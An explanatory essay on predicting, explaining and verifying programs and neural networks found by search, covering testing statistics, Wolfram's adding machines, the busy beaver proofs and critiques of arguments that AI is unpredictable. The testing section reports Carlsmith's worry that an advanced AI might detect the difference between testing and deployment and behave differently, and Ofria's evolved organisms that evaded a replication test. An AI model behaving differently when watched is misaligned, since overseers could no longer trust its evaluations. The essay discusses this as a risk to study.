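# Predicting and verifying systems found by large-scale search over programs or models

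## What does it mean to find a system by search, and what is there to predict or verify?

Engineers can either design a machine or program, choosing each part for a reason, or search for one, using a procedure that tries or adjusts very many candidates and keeps those that score well. Plant breeders were searching in this sense long before anyone knew about genes. In artificial intelligence (AI), search has largely overtaken design. For example, nobody knows how to write a program by hand that tells photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, but a search over neural networks finds one easily.

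Whoever runs the search knows how the winning system scored, but it is less clear what else they know about it. They may want to predict what the system will do on a new input, explain why it behaves as it does, or verify that it will never do a particular harmful thing. Achieving one of these does not guarantee the others.

### Programs, networks and gradient descent

A program is a finite list of instructions that a computer follows mechanically. For proofs about programs, mathematicians use the Turing machine, a simplified computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. It has an endless tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. A typical rule is "in state A, on reading a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go to state B". One of the states means "stop". Given enough time, such a machine can carry out any computation that a modern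 computer can. Because a table of rules is small and finite, the most literal way to search for a machine is to list every table of a given size and try them all.

The halting question is whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Running the program settles the question only if it stops, because a program that has run for a billion steps may still stop on the next one. Turing proved that no program answers the question correctly in every case. Suppose a program H did. Then somebody could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D loops for ever if H answers "halts" and stops if H answers "runs for ever", so H is wrong about what D does when given its own text. Rice's theorem extends the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. Both theorems rule out only a method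 that works for all programs, so the answer for a particular program may still be easy to find.

A neural network is also a program, but it consists almost entirely of numbers. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each unit in the first layer has its own weight for every number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The results become the input of the next layer, and the last layer produces the output. The weights and a few added constants are the network's parameters. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, and large language models (networks that predict text) have billions.

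Nobody picks these values by hand. Engineers start from random ones and define a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of training examples. Calculus then gives the gradient: how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The engineers' software nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss,

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the parameters, L for the loss and η for a small step size. It repeats this a great many times. The procedure, gradient descent, visits only a thin trail of networks through an enormous hypothesis space (the set of all candidates that the search could return). It is search all the same, since it keeps moving to candidates that score better, and what they look like inside counts for nothing unless somebody puts it into the score. People do choose the architecture, the number of parameters, the training process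 and the evaluation criteria. The system that results is still in many respects a black box, as Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts it, and its makers have to run further experiments to learn what it can do.

### What a designer has that a searcher lacks

Alex Flint's essay *Search versus design* (2020) gives a careful account of this difference and of how people come to trust the things they build. Flint describes a designer as alternating between construction, which means putting materials together until something works, and factorisation, which means rearranging the result into parts that can each be described briefly. For example, a programmer who has written tangled code for minimising a function will move it into its own block and write above it that, given a convex function and a starting point, it returns the minimum. The programmer can then rely on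 that description without remembering how the code works.

Flint calls such a sentence a "helpful story" if it is both simple and accurate. A story is simple if a human can easily grasp it using concepts they already have, which is different from being short in bits. It is accurate if people can treat the artefact as though it really were that simple without being harmed or surprised. An accurate forecast of the artefact's behaviour is not enough, because it may not show anyone how to use the artefact to build something larger. Flint calls an artefact together with a helpful story an "abstraction layer". A "comprehensible artefact" is an abstraction layer whose parts are themselves comprehensible artefacts, with only a limited amount of glue between the parts and the whole.

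A car meets this definition, but a tree does not, even after centuries of botany. The cat-and-dog network has a clear story as a whole, which is that it takes an image and returns a label. Other programs can therefore use it as a component, but nobody can break it into parts that have stories of their own.

Search builds a system without factorising it into parts. Flint argues that this yields tangled artefacts because the vast majority of valid Python programs are spaghetti code, and nothing steers a search that scores only performance towards the few tidy ones. Even if the search started at a tidy program, each gradient step would probably lead away from it. The argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the search has no bias of its own towards orderly candidates, which needs to be tested by experiment.

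Prediction and verification matter in practice because people need grounds to trust a system. The US aviation regulator approves a new aircraft based on both tests and the manufacturer's description of how each subsystem works. Carlsmith makes the same point about bridges and rockets, which engineers build part by part from physical principles they understand, but cautions that how much of the safety of past technologies came from understanding, and how much from trial and error, is an empirical question that case studies could help answer.

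Readers who replied to Flint's essay questioned the same point. One pointed out that breeders remade plants and animals over ten thousand years with hardly any design. The smallpox vaccine came before any clear concept of a virus, and drug development still looks more like search than design. People trust many of the results because of long experience with them, so understanding cannot be the only basis for trust. The same reader granted, though, that drug developers have serious trouble working out which drugs deserve trust.

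Another objection was that evolution is a search, yet it produced animals with a tube for food, bones for support and muscles that pull. Someone who knew only that a blind search had made an animal would have expected a featureless mess. A third reader thought this held only at the level of organs, and that anyone who tries to apply the knowledge in medicine or nutrition soon gets stuck. Flint's essay allows that natural selection somewhat favors separable parts, since a genome can store only a limited amount of information. His answer about neural networks was that separable parts are not enough, because without stories about what the parts do, people still have to work everything out from scratch.

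Others doubted that design and search can be cleanly separated, since designers test and revise, and may well search through mental models without noticing. One reply proposed a better distinction, which is whether the artefact works because of the story about how it works or because of the evaluation. A network works just as well if a story fitted to it afterwards is false, so its good performance is no evidence for the story. Rohin Shah, in the *Alignment Newsletter* (2020), a weekly digest of research, judged that Flint's account of design "seems roughly right, though obscuring details", which seems fair. The contrast is one of degree but still real, because a designer normally ends up with an account of the artefact, while a searcher has to develop one separately.

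The most relevant reply was that people can rely on a program no one understands if the search also returns a formal proof that it works, such as a proof that a sorting program sorts. This works wherever there is a formal criterion of success. It fails for a task such as turning a picture of a horse into a picture of a zebra, because nobody can write the criterion down.

### Prediction, explanation and verification

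Langton's ant, which the computer scientist Chris Langton invented in 1986, is simple enough to show how these things differ. It is a Turing machine whose tape is a two-dimensional grid of squares, each white or black. The ant turns right on a white square and left on a black one, then flips the square's colour and moves forward one square. Starting on an all-white grid, it makes neat patterns for a few hundred steps and then an irregular mess until nearly step 10,000. It then repeats a cycle of 104 steps for ever, building a straight "highway" that leads away from the mess.

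*Prediction* means saying what a system will do on inputs it has not been run on. If we scatter a few black squares on the plane in a pattern nobody has tried, we can safely predict that the ant will eventually build a highway, because it has done so from every finite pattern tested. Nobody has explained why the rule leads to a highway or proved that it always does.

An *explanation* is an account, derived from a system's structure, of why the system behaves as it does. Every turn of the ant has a complete explanation. For example, the ant turned left at some step because the square was black, and the square was black because it started white and the ant had already crossed it an odd number of times. But this explanation doesn't let us forecast how the plane will look 5,000 steps after the ant starts on an untried pattern, or guarantee anything about the ant's behavior.

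*Verification* means proving that a system meets a specification on every input covered, where a specification is a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Let the specification be that the ant never stays for ever inside a bounded region. Mathematicians have proved this for every starting pattern, and the proof is short:

- The ant turns at every step, so its moves alternate between horizontal and vertical, and it always enters a given square along the same axis.
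- The rule is reversible: from any position one can work out the previous one. In a bounded region the ant would have only finitely many arrangements to pass through, so it would have to repeat one. Reversibility then puts it on a closed loop, and it visits every square on its route again and again.
- Take the highest row it visits, and the rightmost square it visits in that row. If it enters that square horizontally, it must come from the left and leave downwards, which is a right turn, every time. But it flips the colour on each visit, so the next turn there has to be a left. Vertical entry leads to the same contradiction.

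This guarantee covers infinitely many cases, but it doesn't help predict where the ant will be at step 5,000 or explain why highways form. It does explain why nothing can confine the ant to a bounded region. Proofs by hand often give this kind of explanation, while a proof that a computer completes case by case may give none.

The ant was designed rather than found by search, and its rule fits in two sentences. Being able to read all of a system's rules is weaker than any of the three.

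### What testing can establish

People have neither a proof nor an explanation for most systems found by search, so they test them. Flint gives the example of a neural network trained to sort lists of whole numbers. The conditions for testing are nearly ideal because the specification is exact, training examples are easy to generate, and the possible inputs are well understood. Even if the network passed every test, Flint would not trust it where lives were at risk, because there are always lists that no one has tried.

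The strength of such evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, and a tester picks m inputs at random, independently of one another. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all of them pass with probability

(1 − p)^m.

A system with failure rate p = 1/16 would pass all m = 50 tests with probability (15/16)^50, or about 4%, so fifty clean tests are decent evidence that the true failure rate is below 1/16.

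Ruling out rare failures takes far more tests. To rule out a failure rate of p with 95% confidence, the tester needs m tests without a failure, where (1 − p)^m is at most 0.05, so m must be at least about 3/p. For a failure rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million tests. A system with exactly that failure rate would have a 37% chance of passing one million tests. Such failures can still be frequent in use, since a service that handles 100 million requests a day would fail about 100 times a day.

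The "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were as high as one in a million, a run this clean would happen at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the system has a 95% probability of being safe.

Testing gives a sampling estimate, a figure for how often something happens, obtained by running the system and counting. (A mechanistic estimate is a figure for the same quantity deduced from the weights or the code.) A sampling estimate describes a rate, and it can't establish what happens on every input unless the tests cover every input. A tester can verify a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers by running all 65,536 possible inputs, but there are about 10^96 possible lists of ten 32-bit numbers, far too many to run.

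For many purposes, knowing the error rate is enough. One reader who replied to Flint argued that a network with several million clean tests would be a better choice than a human sorting by hand, but added that no one should build a system in which a single wrong output is catastrophic. The reader also required that the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the tests, because the error rate calculated from the tests may not apply otherwise.

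The p in the formula is the failure rate on the inputs the tester draws. The failure rate in use, q, can differ under distribution shift, which is a change between the inputs a system was trained or tested on and those it receives later. If no input is more than R times as common in use as in testing, q is at most R times p. With R = 1,000, the 3 million clean tests that ruled out a failure rate of one in a million in testing rule out only a rate of one in a thousand in use. If some inputs in use could never have appeared in the tests, R is infinite and this bound no longer limits q. For example, a network that sorts lists of up to 100 items perfectly but fails on longer ones will pass any number of tests on lists within that limit.

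Carlsmith thinks it is very difficult, perhaps impossible, to keep the two distributions close for an advanced AI system. The world changes, partly because of the system's own actions. Putting a system to use also normally gives it more influence than it had in testing. This is itself a difference in its inputs, and a sophisticated enough system might detect it and respond to it. Test results would then be a poor guide to how the system behaves outside testing.

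A search has already produced a rudimentary version of this. In a case that Carlsmith cites, the computer scientist Charles Ofria was evolving simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. His software moved each new mutant into a separate test environment, measured its replication rate and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Soon the population consisted of organisms that stopped replicating when their inputs matched the test environment and resumed outside it. Ofria then randomised the test inputs to remove this cue. The next organisms to spread performed the tasks that sped up their replication at random, only some of the time, so some of them passed the test and replicated faster afterwards.

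## What turns up when every small program is tried?

The most thorough kind of search tests every program of a given size and keeps those that pass. In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram used this kind of search to study how programs that seem correct go wrong. He searched all Turing machines with two symbols and two, three or four states for ones that add 1 to a whole number.

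### Machines that almost add one

Each machine starts with a number n in binary on its tape and its head on the last digit. It finishes when the head moves to the right of where it started, and the tape then holds the output. A three-state table has six entries, one for each state and symbol. Each entry can be any of 12 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions to move, three states to go to), so there are 12^6 tables, or about 3 million. Wolfram counts 8,934 that add 1 correctly. More than 9 million of the 4 billion or so four-state machines also do.

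Adding 1 in binary means changing the 1s at the end of the number to 0s and the 0 before them to 1. For example, 1011 (eleven) becomes 1100 (twelve). One of Wolfram's three-state machines does this correctly for 0 to 6, but turns 7 into 9. It then fails at every eighth number, giving 18 for 15, 25 for 23 and 36 for 31. Its head moves left to carry the 1 and should then return without changing anything, but if the number ends in 111, the head makes what Wolfram calls "little extra jigs" on the way back and writes wrong digits.

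The following table gives the same outputs for every n and is easier to trace by hand, since its head goes straight back:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 0, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 0, move right, go to C | never happens |
| C | write 0, move right, go to A | never happens |

For the input 7, the tape starts as 111. In state A the head moves left, changing all three 1s to 0s, until it reaches the blank square before them, which counts as a 0, and writes a 1 there. The tape now holds 1000, which is 8, the right answer, but the head still has to cross the three 0s again. It crosses the first in state B and the second in state C, which puts the machine back in state A for the third. In state A the machine replaces a 0 with a 1, so the tape ends up as 1001, which is 9. For the input 3 the head has only two 0s to cross,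 so it has left the number by the time the machine returns to state A.

Whether this machine fails depends only on how many 1s the input ends in. The smallest number that ends in m 1s is 2^m − 1, whose binary digits are all 1, so a machine that mishandles carries of length m will first fail there. Wolfram found that first failures were most likely at numbers of this form. The latest first failure was at 3 for two-state machines, at 15 for three-state machines and at 63 for four-state machines. One four-state machine is right for every number up to 62 but gives 72 for 63.

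Other requirements had exceptions too. Two machines gave the same outputs until n = 27. Another stopped normally until n = 42, where it spread along the tape for ever. One that had given only even outputs produced a 9 at n = 32.

How easily a tester finds such a failure depends on the choice of inputs. One three-state machine fails on every number that ends in 1111 in binary, which is one number in sixteen, starting with 15. Testing it on 0 to 14 would reveal nothing wrong, but testing it on fifty large numbers picked at random would expose the failure about 96% of the time. Machines that first fail at the largest inputs are also very rare, according to Wolfram, while correct ones number in the millions. A search that tested four-state machines on 0 to 62 and picked at random from those that passed would therefore nearly always return a correct one.

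### Short proofs for the smallest machines

Wolfram also proved some machines correct for every input. A slightly simplified version of the machine in the table above shows how. When it crosses a 0 in state B, it stays in B, so it no longer needs state C. The claim is that if the head starts in state A at the right-hand end of a 0 followed by m 1s, the machine replaces them with a 1 followed by m 0s, and the head leaves on the right in state B.

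- If m = 0, the head reads the 0, writes a 1 and moves right into state B, as claimed.
- Suppose the claim holds for some m, and take a 0 followed by m + 1 1s. The first step changes the last 1 to a 0 and moves the head left, so it is now at the end of a 0 followed by m 1s. By assumption the machine turns these into a 1 and m 0s and leaves them on the right in state B. It then crosses the one remaining 0, which it does not change, and leaves in state B.

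The claim therefore holds for every m. The same argument fails for the faulty machine, because the state in which its head leaves depends on m.

Seventeen two-state machines add 1 correctly, and they fall into three classes. Wolfram wrote the rules of a machine from each class as axioms and used an automated theorem prover to look for a proof. Each proof ended with an induction like the one above. A short proof can cover infinitely many inputs because a longer carry only makes the machine repeat the same moves. He reports that proofs for three-state machines are still manageable, but he expects proofs for larger machines to become arbitrarily long. He describes no proofs for the 9 million four-state machines, so that figure is best read as the number of machines for which no failure has been found.

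Failing to find a proof that a machine is correct is only weak evidence of a bug. The prover would search forever if the machine had a bug, because no proof would exist, but it might also search for a very long time if the machine were correct. Running the machine on more inputs, however, will eventually expose a bug if there is one.

### A complicated pattern that always comes out right

Proof is sometimes possible even when a program's behaviour looks too complicated to analyse. Wolfram's example is a cellular automaton, a row of coloured cells that all change at once, each based on its own colour and its neighbours' colours. He looked for three-colour rules that double their input, so that a block of n non-white cells eventually settles into 2n non-white cells. Some rules did this for small blocks but failed at n = 14, 24 or 32.

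Some of the rules that never failed produce such regular patterns that anyone can see they always will work. Others produce a tangle. Wolfram ran one of the tangled ones for blocks of up to 100,000 cells without finding a failure. It took about 7.16n steps to settle, but with fluctuations that looked random, and he has no way to be sure that they will never lead to a bug. Another takes about 9n steps and fluctuates in a similar way, yet he found an argument that it always succeeds:

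- A white "rind" borders the pattern. Under the rule, the rind can only stay where it is or move left, so the pattern can never spread beyond it.
- Inside the rind there are only two colours, which we can call 0 and 1. Leaving the third colour out of the rule gives a well-known two-colour rule, rule 122. Under rule 122 a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, or if it is a 0 between two 1s. Otherwise it becomes 0.
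- Since the pattern cannot spread, it could fail to settle only by repeating itself for ever. For that the rind would have to stop moving left, and it stops only if every cell inside has become 0.
- Rule 122 does not let a pattern die out like this. The cell just beyond an outermost 1 has exactly one neighbour that is 1, so it becomes 1 at the next step. The rind therefore keeps eating into the pattern until the automaton settles.

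Wolfram outlines this argument and relies on pictures for parts of it. The argument verifies the one property he had asked for, but doesn't predict how many steps the automaton will take for a particular n. It works because the property depends on two simple facts about the boundary and the interior. Wolfram couldn't see these facts in plots of the settling times and found them only by looking at a picture of the whole computation. Other tangled rules may not have similar facts to find. He thinks most don't have enough of them to rule out every surprise, because of computational irreducibility (for some processes, finding the outcome takes about as much work as running them).

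### The busy beaver problem

For machines of a fixed size, a finite number of tests is always enough in principle. There are only finitely many four-state machines, and each one that fails to add 1 has a first input on which it fails, so one of these inputs is the largest. If Wolfram is right that the largest is 63, any four-state machine that passes every test from 0 to 63 is correct for all inputs.

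However, no program can compute this threshold for every size. For any program P, we can build a machine that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs n + 1 only if P has not stopped. This machine has a bug if and only if P eventually halts, so a program that computed the thresholds would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The busy beaver problem, which the mathematician Tibor Radó posed in 1962, is to find a threshold of the same kind. It concerns two-symbol Turing machines with n states, each started on a tape of 0s. S(n) is the largest number of steps that any of these machines takes before halting, excluding those that run forever. Anyone who knows S(n) can tell whether such a machine halts by running it for S(n) steps. Finding S(n) means deciding, for every n-state machine, whether it halts.

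The first four Busy Beaver values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. A year later Allen Brady, who had settled the four-state case, predicted that nobody would ever prove this to be the maximum. In 2024 an online group of volunteers, most without academic posts, proved that it is the maximum. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof.

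There are about 16.7 trillion five-state tables, but most differ only in entries that the machine never uses. The proof therefore starts from an empty table and fills in an entry only when the machine reaches it, branching over every possible instruction. For example, if the first instruction is to move right and stay in state A, the head will run along the blank tape forever. The proof can then settle all 21^9 (nearly 800 billion) tables with that first instruction without filling in the other nine entries. It also counts tables that differ only in the names of their states as one machine, which leaves 181,385,789 machines.

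The group then wrote "deciders", programs that each settle a large family of machines. Most of them look for a set of tape configurations that includes the starting one but no halting one, and that the machine cannot leave in a single step. A machine with such a set never halts, however irregularly it moves within the set. The doubling automaton's rind works the same way, confining the pattern without anyone having to work out the details.

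No decider worked on thirteen of the machines, so each needed its own proof. One of them, Skelet #1, settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps. Another, Skelet #17, fitted none of the known types of machine. *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number* (Xu, 2024) is devoted to proving that it never halts. The formal version of that proof is nearly 7,000 lines long.

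A contributor known only as mxdys combined everything into one proof in Coq (since renamed Rocq), a proof assistant, or software that checks every step of a formal proof. The proof lists all 181 million machines and runs the deciders inside Coq, which takes about 45 minutes on 13 processor cores. Anyone who trusts Coq needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem's statement and definitions. By contrast, Brady finished his 1983 proof for four states by going through printouts of the remaining machines until he was satisfied that none would ever stop.

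### Why Antihydra is hard

For six states, the list has about 33 billion machines, and proving that some of them never halt seems to need new mathematics. The best-known is Antihydra, which mxdys singled out in June 2024. Its table is as short as any other six-state machine's, and researchers soon worked out what it does:

1. Start with x = 8 and a counter at 0.
2. If x is even, add 2 to the counter and replace x with 3x/2. If x is odd, subtract 1 from the counter and replace x with (3x − 1)/2.
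3. Halt if the counter reaches −1. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The values of x begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135. Antihydra halts only if at some point there have been more than twice as many odd values as even ones. If even and odd values are about equally common, the counter rises by about one half per round on average, as it has so far. *Antihydra*, a page the volunteers maintain on BusyBeaverWiki, reports a simulation of 2^38 rounds (about 275 billion), after which the counter was above 2^37.

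The probability argument treats each round as a coin toss. Let r be the probability that the counter ever falls to one below its present value. Half the time it does so at once. Otherwise it rises by 2 and then has to fall by 3 in all, which has probability r^3. So

r = ½ + ½r^3,

and the solution that applies to a counter that drifts upwards is r = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. To fall from 2^37 to −1, the counter must drop one level more than 2^37 times, which has a probability below 10^(−28,723,042,564). Researchers say that Antihydra "probviously" runs for ever, a blend of "probably" and "obviously" that the mathematician John Conway coined.

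This is overwhelming evidence but not a proof, because Antihydra's sequence is fixed, not random. A proof would have to rule out some hidden regularity that eventually favours odd numbers. The problem comes down to whether K(3/2)^n, rounded down, is odd or even for successive n, where K is a particular constant. Mathematicians can prove very little about such sequences, and a similar question about multiples of (3/2)^n, which goes back to Kurt Mahler, has long been open. Probability arguments can also mislead. Blanchard and colleagues point out that a bad model can give a 100% chance of halting for a machine that provably never halts.

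The three-step description above fully explains how Antihydra works, and it is very safe to predict that it will still be running after another billion rounds. However, nobody has proved that it never halts. In *Why Busy Beaver Hunters Fear the Antihydra*, the science journalist Ben Brubaker contrasts it with the five-state champion, which has an equally simple description. That machine also updates a number x repeatedly, starting from 0, and halts when x leaves a remainder of 2 on division by 3. It would take about three tries from a random starting value, but happens to take fifteen from 0. Running the machine was enough to prove that it halts, but this method cannot prove that Antihydra runs forever.

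Some halting machines run for too long to simulate directly. The longest-running six-state machine known to halt takes more steps than 10 to the power 10 to the power 10, and so on, with 11 million tens in the tower. Researchers established this by working out the machine's rules and calculating with them.

### The six-state problem in late 2026

AI has considerably sped up work on the remaining machines. Blanchard and colleagues counted about 1,214 undecided six-state machines in 2025. By 30 October 2026, 608 remained, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*, which counts machines that behave in essentially the same way as one. The number fell from 964 to 797 in September alone, and BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly research log, credits much of that month's progress to AI solvers. According to the August log, mxdys used a language model both to write formal proofs and to find settings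 that let existing deciders settle more machines. BusyBeaverWiki also records that a volunteer used Anthropic's Claude that month to decide the last 290 machines in a variant of the four-state problem. For machines with two states and five symbols, GPT-6 and a mathematical AI system called Aristotle produced 22 proofs, which left 37 machines undecided. According to BusyBeaverWiki, mxdys had confirmed all 22 proofs in Rocq by early November.

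Antihydra was still unsolved at the end of October. For similar reasons, nobody has yet proved that eight other six-state machines listed on the wiki run for ever, though they almost certainly do. Some others almost certainly halt, but nobody can run them for long enough to see it, and one has an estimated 2/5 chance of halting. Blanchard and colleagues predict, partly as a joke about earlier predictions, that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6). Radó called even the four-state case "entirely hopeless" in 1963. No known theorem rules out a proof for Antihydra, and AI has made it riskier to predict that a problem will never be solved.

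There is such a theorem for much larger machines. Researchers have built a 748-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of set theory are inconsistent. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms, or use them to determine S(748).

### How well tiny programs represent the results of a guided search

The busy beaver results include both typical cases and the worst ones. Of the 181 million five-state machines, only 13 needed a special argument. Of the 33 billion six-state machines, 1,303, or about one in 25 million, are undecided when each is counted separately. Existing methods would almost certainly settle whether a randomly chosen small machine halts.

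This is less reassuring than it sounds, because most small machines do nothing useful. Many are easy to decide because they halt at once or repeat a short loop forever, and a search for useful programs would discard them. Difficult machines could make up a much larger share of those it kept. On the other hand, the busy beaver problem is a search for extremes, and someone who wants a program that adds 1 has no reason to prefer the one that runs longest.

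Wolfram's adding machines are a closer comparison because they had to perform a task. Most of the correct three-state machines work in fairly simple ways, although a few use methods he calls "almost absurdly complex". But his counts weight every passing table equally, whereas a guided search such as gradient descent may reach some kinds of solution far more often than others. Gradient descent also adjusts millions or billions of numbers instead of six or eight table entries, and the resulting system usually only has to be right most of the time.

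Wolfram, in *What Is Ruliology?*, describes his subject as the study of what simple rules do when nobody has built them for a purpose. He believes that trained neural networks are much the same underneath and contain no mechanism that people could understand, but his enumerations do not test this. They do show that a program can pass a long run of tests and then fail, and that some questions about very small programs are extremely hard. Larger systems can have the same problems, since an engineer could build a neural network that follows the faulty adding machine's table exactly. Counting tables cannot show how often training would produce such a network.

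Flint claims that a search which scores only performance will return tangled programs. The busy beaver enumerations provide a counterexample. Brubaker reports that the longest-running five- and six-state machines found so far all have fairly simple descriptions, even though researchers picked them for how long they ran, not for how easy they were to understand. Some busy beaver researchers had expected the longest-running machines to be "spaghetti code" that nobody could summarise. These machines may not be typical, though. BusyBeaverWiki lists several undecided six-state machines that behave chaotically and that nobody has connected with any known mathematical problem.

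## Are there proofs that such systems cannot be predicted?

Nobody has proved that Antihydra runs for ever, or that such a proof is impossible. Some authors make the much stronger claim that mathematics rules out predicting advanced AI or verifying that it is safe. The most persistent is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, whose *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) draws on Rice's theorem, computational irreducibility, and his own short proof about agents smarter than people.

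### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns properties of what a program computes, meaning the output, if any, that it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can always tell from a program's text whether that program has the property. One such property is never outputting the word FIRE. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is under a hundred lines long, because that is a property of the text and can be checked by counting lines.

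Suppose a program R could always decide correctly whether a program ever outputs FIRE. For any program Q and input x, we can write a program Z that runs Q on x, without showing Q's output, and then outputs FIRE. Z outputs FIRE exactly when Q halts on x, so we could use R on Z to decide whether Q halts on x. R would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible.

The same proof works for other properties if we change only the last line of Z. A program that never outputs anything either has the property or lacks it, so we make Z end by running a program for which the opposite is true. R's answer then shows whether Q halts, as before.

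Yampolskiy takes Rice's theorem to mean that no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular behaviour, such as producing a specific output. He also quotes Iyad Rahwan and Manuel Cebrian on the limits of verifying "a particular piece of code" without running it. The theorem does not establish such limits for a particular program, because it rules out only a method that correctly answers yes or no for every program. The proof does not apply to a checker that may answer "don't know", such as the busy beaver volunteers' deciders. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, makes the same point about the halting problem, whose undecidability is consistent with having many prediction methods that each work for a broad class of programs.

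Rice's theorem does imply that any set of axioms that proves only true statements will fail to settle the FIRE question for some individual programs. If the axioms settled it for every program, a computer could always find the answer by searching through all possible proofs, which the theorem rules out. For the halting question, the 748-state machine built around set theory is an example of a program that the axioms cannot settle. A search could in principle return such a program, but the theorem doesn't cover typical cases, so it doesn't show how often this would happen. A developer who cannot verify one candidate can also discard it and look for another.

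Most trained networks are far more restricted than Turing machines. A standard image classifier performs a fixed number of multiplications and additions on an input of fixed length and then stops. If it takes pictures of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades of grey, it has 256^784 possible inputs, or about 10^1,888. Any question about its outputs is therefore decidable by running it on every input, although nobody could ever do that much computation. A language model is bounded in the same way if its developers limit the length of the text. The bound disappears if the model runs as an agent that can go on forever and write to an unlimited external memory, which serves as a Turing machine's tape. In practice, memory is finite and operators can limit the number of steps.

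Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that Rice's theorem applies to arbitrary AI models and conclude that developers should not start from arbitrary models. They propose building systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and requiring every system to halt after finitely many steps.

Requiring programs to halt does not by itself make their correctness decidable. The machines described earlier that output n + 1 unless some program has stopped within n steps always halt, yet no method can determine for all of them whether they are always right. The question becomes decidable if the number of inputs is also finite. Building from proven parts also works only for properties that still hold when the parts are combined. Two programs that each halt will still halt when run one after the other, but harmlessness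 may not carry over in this way. For example, a program that writes shopping lists and a program that orders whatever is on a list could each be harmless alone and buy poison together.

### Yampolskiy on verification and explanation

Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, gives an argument against verification that does not depend on Rice's theorem. A proof is only as trustworthy as whatever checks it. The checking software may have a bug, so it needs a checker too, and the chain continues until it reaches a human whose reasoning nobody can verify. Yampolskiy infers that people can never be completely certain that a proof is correct, and that AI is therefore "unverifiable and so potentially unsafe".

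This regress applies to every theorem and every bridge, so it gives no special reason to distrust AI. Yampolskiy accepts that it applies to his own argument, which he describes as probably correct but not guaranteed to be. He also grants that probabilistic methods can give people as much assurance as they are willing to commit resources to. Assurance can grow quickly with more checkers. If each of three independent checkers would miss a certain flaw one time in a hundred, all three would miss it one time in a million.

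The calculation fails if the checkers share code or a mistaken definition, because they will then tend to miss the same flaws. A wrong specification is worse, because any number of perfect checkers would confirm that the system meets it. Yampolskiy quotes Sanjit Seshia and colleagues, who warn that for some AI systems it may be impossible even to list the features of the environment that a formal model must include. This difficulty is more serious than the regress because more checking does not reduce it.

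Yampolskiy (2019) makes a parallel claim about explanation in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagines a network that decides on mortgages by weighing a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that cites only the two most important facts is inaccurate, because the other 98 also counted, while one that lists every weight is just a copy of the network. He uses a counting argument from data compression to show that a short, fully accurate explanation need not exist. There are 2^N strings of N bits but only 2^N − 1 shorter ones, so no lossless method can shorten them all. Fewer than one string in 500 can be shortened by ten bits or more.

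The count applies to strings picked at random. A trained network was selected by a search for fitting data with regularities in them, so the count does not show that its behaviour is incompressible. The count also concerns only explanations that lose no information, while Flint's "helpful stories" only have to be accurate enough that people who rely on them come to no harm.

### Computational irreducibility

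If Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility held for a particular AI system, it would be a more direct obstacle to predicting that system than Rice's theorem is, because it concerns single processes rather than programs as a class.

Many computations have shortcuts. Suppose a bacterium and all its descendants divide once per generation. Counting the new bacteria one at a time takes 2^n − 1 additions to reach generation n, doubling the total each generation takes n steps, and computing 2^n by repeated squaring takes roughly log n multiplications. Wolfram claims that many processes have no such shortcut, so predicting what they will do takes about as much computation as running them. He derives this from a conjecture that any process that does not settle into a constant or repeating pattern can perform every computation a Turing machine can.

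His main examples are the elementary cellular automata, in which each cell is black or white and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two nearest neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns an outcome to each, so there are 2^8 = 256 rules. Under Rule 30, a cell turns black if either its left neighbour is black or at least one of itself and its right neighbour is black, but not both. Starting from one black cell, the centre column begins black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, and continues with no visible pattern.

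"As much computation" is vague. Reaching row n of Rule 30 takes n steps if all the cells change at once, but about n² if a computer updates them one at a time. Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye proposed a more exact definition in 2013, which Tabatabaei Ghomi summarises. Let f_n be the state of a process after n steps. The process is irreducible if:

1. no algorithm computes f_n with a lower time complexity than running the process, where time complexity is how the number of operations grows with n, ignoring constant factors;
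2. any other algorithm that computes f_n has to pass through intermediate results from which f_1, f_2 and so on up to f_(n−1) follow by a very short calculation.

A proof that ignores constant factors still allows for prediction, because a computer that performs the same steps a thousand times faster than the original process will finish long before it.

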